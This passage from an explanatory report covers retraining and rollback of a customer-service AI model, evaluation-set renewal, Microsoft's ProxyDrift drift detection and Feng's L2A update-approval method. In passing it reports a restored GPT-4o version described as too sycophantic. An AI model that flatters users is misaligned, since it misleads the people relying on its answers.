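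It also did poorly on a test of subtly corrupted data, where rollback ought to help. The system rolled back about nine times per run but finished behind both scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining. Removing the canary stages, and with them the ability to roll back, improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. The models were small and eventually had access to every label, and the score counted all errors equally. A language-model company may have more to lose from one bad release, but these experiments don't prove that rollback does more good than harm.

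Retraining can also introduce a new fault. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, that corrupted the updates to a model's weights while the usual training metrics looked normal. The company should therefore test the retrained candidate on the requests that caused the alarm as well as on the usual test questions.

### What a rollback leaves behind

The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* commonly keep old versions as fallbacks, but an old version may handle current traffic less well. Suppose a fault in the current version makes 3% of all answers wrong, but that version has learned to answer 85% of coffee-machine questions correctly, while the earlier version gets only 35% right. If those questions make up 5% of traffic, rolling back adds 2.5 percentage points of new errors and removes 3, for a net gain of only half a point. The company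 may still prefer to roll back if the fault involves electrical safety. It could also send coffee-machine questions to the current version and everything else to the earlier one.

The older version restored in a rollback may have faults of its own, as when OpenAI restored a GPT-4o version that its chief executive had also described as too sycophantic. It may also work badly with a prompt or search index that engineers have changed since it was last in use. The company should test the exact combination of model, prompt and search index before restoring it.

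Restoring the weights doesn't undo other changes. If someone overwrote a correct help article, the old model will read the new, wrong one. Some assistants also store notes about users for later conversations. If the faulty version wrote "eligible for a late refund" in a customer's notes, the restored version may repeat the promise. The wrong answers also remain in the training logs. A version that gives wrong answers in 3% of conversations adds about 4,300 such conversations to the logs in ten days. The company can find these records only if it stored the model version with every log entry and note.

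After a rollback, the company also has to decide when retraining can resume. Sadeghian and colleagues compared a fixed waiting period with one that ended once 200 consecutive inputs had looked clean. In their first test, the choice of waiting period had no measurable effect. They then built a data stream in which a real change arrived soon after a period of corruption. In all 30 runs, the fixed period was still blocking retraining when the change came, while the flexible one had already ended. Final accuracy was 62.5% with the fixed period and 67.0% with the flexible one. Because they chose the timing to produce this situation, the result shows only that a fixed wait can block a necessary update.

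### Renewing the held-out set

A fixed set of 1,000 questions lets the appliance company compare this week's model with last year's, but the questions go out of date as products and policies change. Replacing them every month keeps the test close to what customers currently ask, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If the incumbent scored 90% on September's questions and the candidate scores 87% on October's, the candidate may be worse or the questions may be harder.

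The company can use a fixed core together with a dated sample of recent requests, and run both models on each part. For example:

| | Fixed core, 600 questions | October sample, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 540 right (90.0%) | 340 right (85.0%) |
| Candidate | 537 right (89.5%) | 348 right (87.0%) |

The apparent three-point loss is a two-point gain on October's questions. With 6% disagreement, the standard error of that gain is about 1.2 points, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. It does show that the lower score is due to the questions, not the candidate.

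The company should treat the core and the dated samples as separate slices, each with its own pass rule. When a policy changes, staff should correct the affected answers in the core and rescore every model version they still want to compare. They should also keep the dated samples, so that a year later they can use December's questions to check whether the assistant still handles Christmas deliveries. Each sample must stay out of the training logs.

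Renewing the test can also add the system's own mistakes to the reference answers. Suppose the incumbent drafts the reference answers for 400 new questions and gets 40 wrong. Reviewers correct 28 of them but miss 12. The incumbent will score 372, although only 360 of its answers are right. A candidate gives the correct answer to ten of the 12 and otherwise matches the incumbent. It is right on 370 questions, but those ten answers count as errors, so it scores 362 and its gain of 2.5 percentage points appears as a loss of the same size. Reviewers can avoid this by writing each answer from the company's policies before they see a draft.

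### Matching a test set to private traffic

Some companies can't copy recent requests into a test set because privacy rules prevent staff from reading them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's solution, ProxyDrift. Inside the protected production system, a language model summarizes each request along 17 dimensions, such as the user's intent, tone and subject. Software directly measures four others, including length and language. Only these summaries leave the protected system.

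ProxyDrift then compares the summaries of live traffic with those of a test set. For each dimension, it calculates

alignment = 1 − distance between the two distributions / average distance after random shuffling.

If the distance is 0.2 and randomly shuffling the test set's category shares gives an average distance of 0.5, the alignment is 0.6. Identical distributions score 1, and negative values count as 0. The overall score gives more weight to dimensions that experts consider important and less to those that largely repeat others.

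To build a new test set, ProxyDrift samples artificial summaries that preserve the strongest links between dimensions, so it rarely pairs a legal document with a casual tone. A language model then turns each summary into a request. Compared with one week of Excel traffic from April 2026, Microsoft's old hand-written test set had an alignment of 0.284, and the generated set scored 0.917. The generated set scored high partly because ProxyDrift samples from the same distributions it uses to measure alignment. Even a simpler method that ignored links between dimensions scored 0.897.

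The product also scored lower on the new requests. An automated grader's average score, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.29 to 3.71 for accuracy and from 3.85 to 3.44 for reliability. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the results. That is plausible because the old set matched the traffic poorly, but generated requests may also be harder for reasons unrelated to what users ask. Another language model distinguished the generated requests from human ones only 54% of the time without hints, and 65% of the time with a list of typical signs.

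Microsoft has deployed ProxyDrift in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users, where it monitors several applications continuously and generates test data weekly. The summaries have also guided a repair. Users seemed less satisfied with answers to Excel questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting, although none of the four differences was statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Engineers found that the software dropped some of this information before passing a workbook to the model. After they restored much of it, the assistant answered satisfactorily in eight of 20 sampled cases that had failed. Retraining on the old logs would not have supplied the missing information.

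Levit and colleagues found links between some dimensions and users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but left the relationship with runtime quality metrics to future work. A high alignment score shows that the test set resembles the traffic along the chosen dimensions, but it doesn't measure whether the assistant answers correctly. A company that generates test questions this way still has to supply trusted answers.

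### Choosing how readily to approve updates

Even with a representative test set, how strict the gate should be depends on how customers' needs change. If they change quickly, long testing keeps an outdated model in service, but if they change unpredictably, a model that did well last month may fail next month. The approval policies described earlier assume a stable population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* presents a method by the biostatistician Jean Feng that adjusts its approval strategy as labeled results come in.

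The method, L2A (short for "learning to approve"), runs several strategies at once. One accepts almost every new model immediately, another requires a statistical test, and a third, called MarkovHedge, expects frequent and possibly hostile changes. A fourth never uses a model and refers every case to a human or another fallback, at a fixed cost. Each strategy starts with the same weight. After each period, L2A calculates

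new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−learning rate × loss),

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two strategies have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the learning rate is 1.6. The better one's weight rises from 50% to 58% after one period and to 83% after five such periods. L2A combines the strategies' choices according to these weights, so it also refers more cases when the models do badly.

Feng proved that the expected average loss over the whole period stays below the cost of a referral plus a chosen margin. The proof assumes that the population changes by a limited amount at each step and that every period provides a random sample with trusted labels. The guarantee applies only to the average. If loss is 0.05 in 45 periods and 0.50 in five, the average is 0.095, which may be acceptable even though the loss in the five bad periods was not. The margin can also be wide, and in the simulations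 it was 60% of the referral cost.

Feng simulated two situations with a changing population and two with a stable one. The statistical test did well when the population was stable but poorly when changes followed each approval, and MarkovHedge did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four situations.

The advantage was smaller on real data. In ten years of intensive-care records, the average loss when predicting deaths was about 0.08 with L2A and 0.075 when every quarterly update was approved immediately. When predicting star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, L2A did almost as well as repeated statistical tests. In both cases a simpler strategy was slightly better, but a company would not have known in advance which one to choose.

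The appliance company could treat a transfer to staff as the referral option, but it could not use the rest of L2A unchanged. L2A averages several models' numerical predictions, which doesn't work for written answers. The company would instead have to choose one model version for each conversation. L2A also controls only one measure of loss, and Feng notes that real systems need several, including separate results for subgroups.
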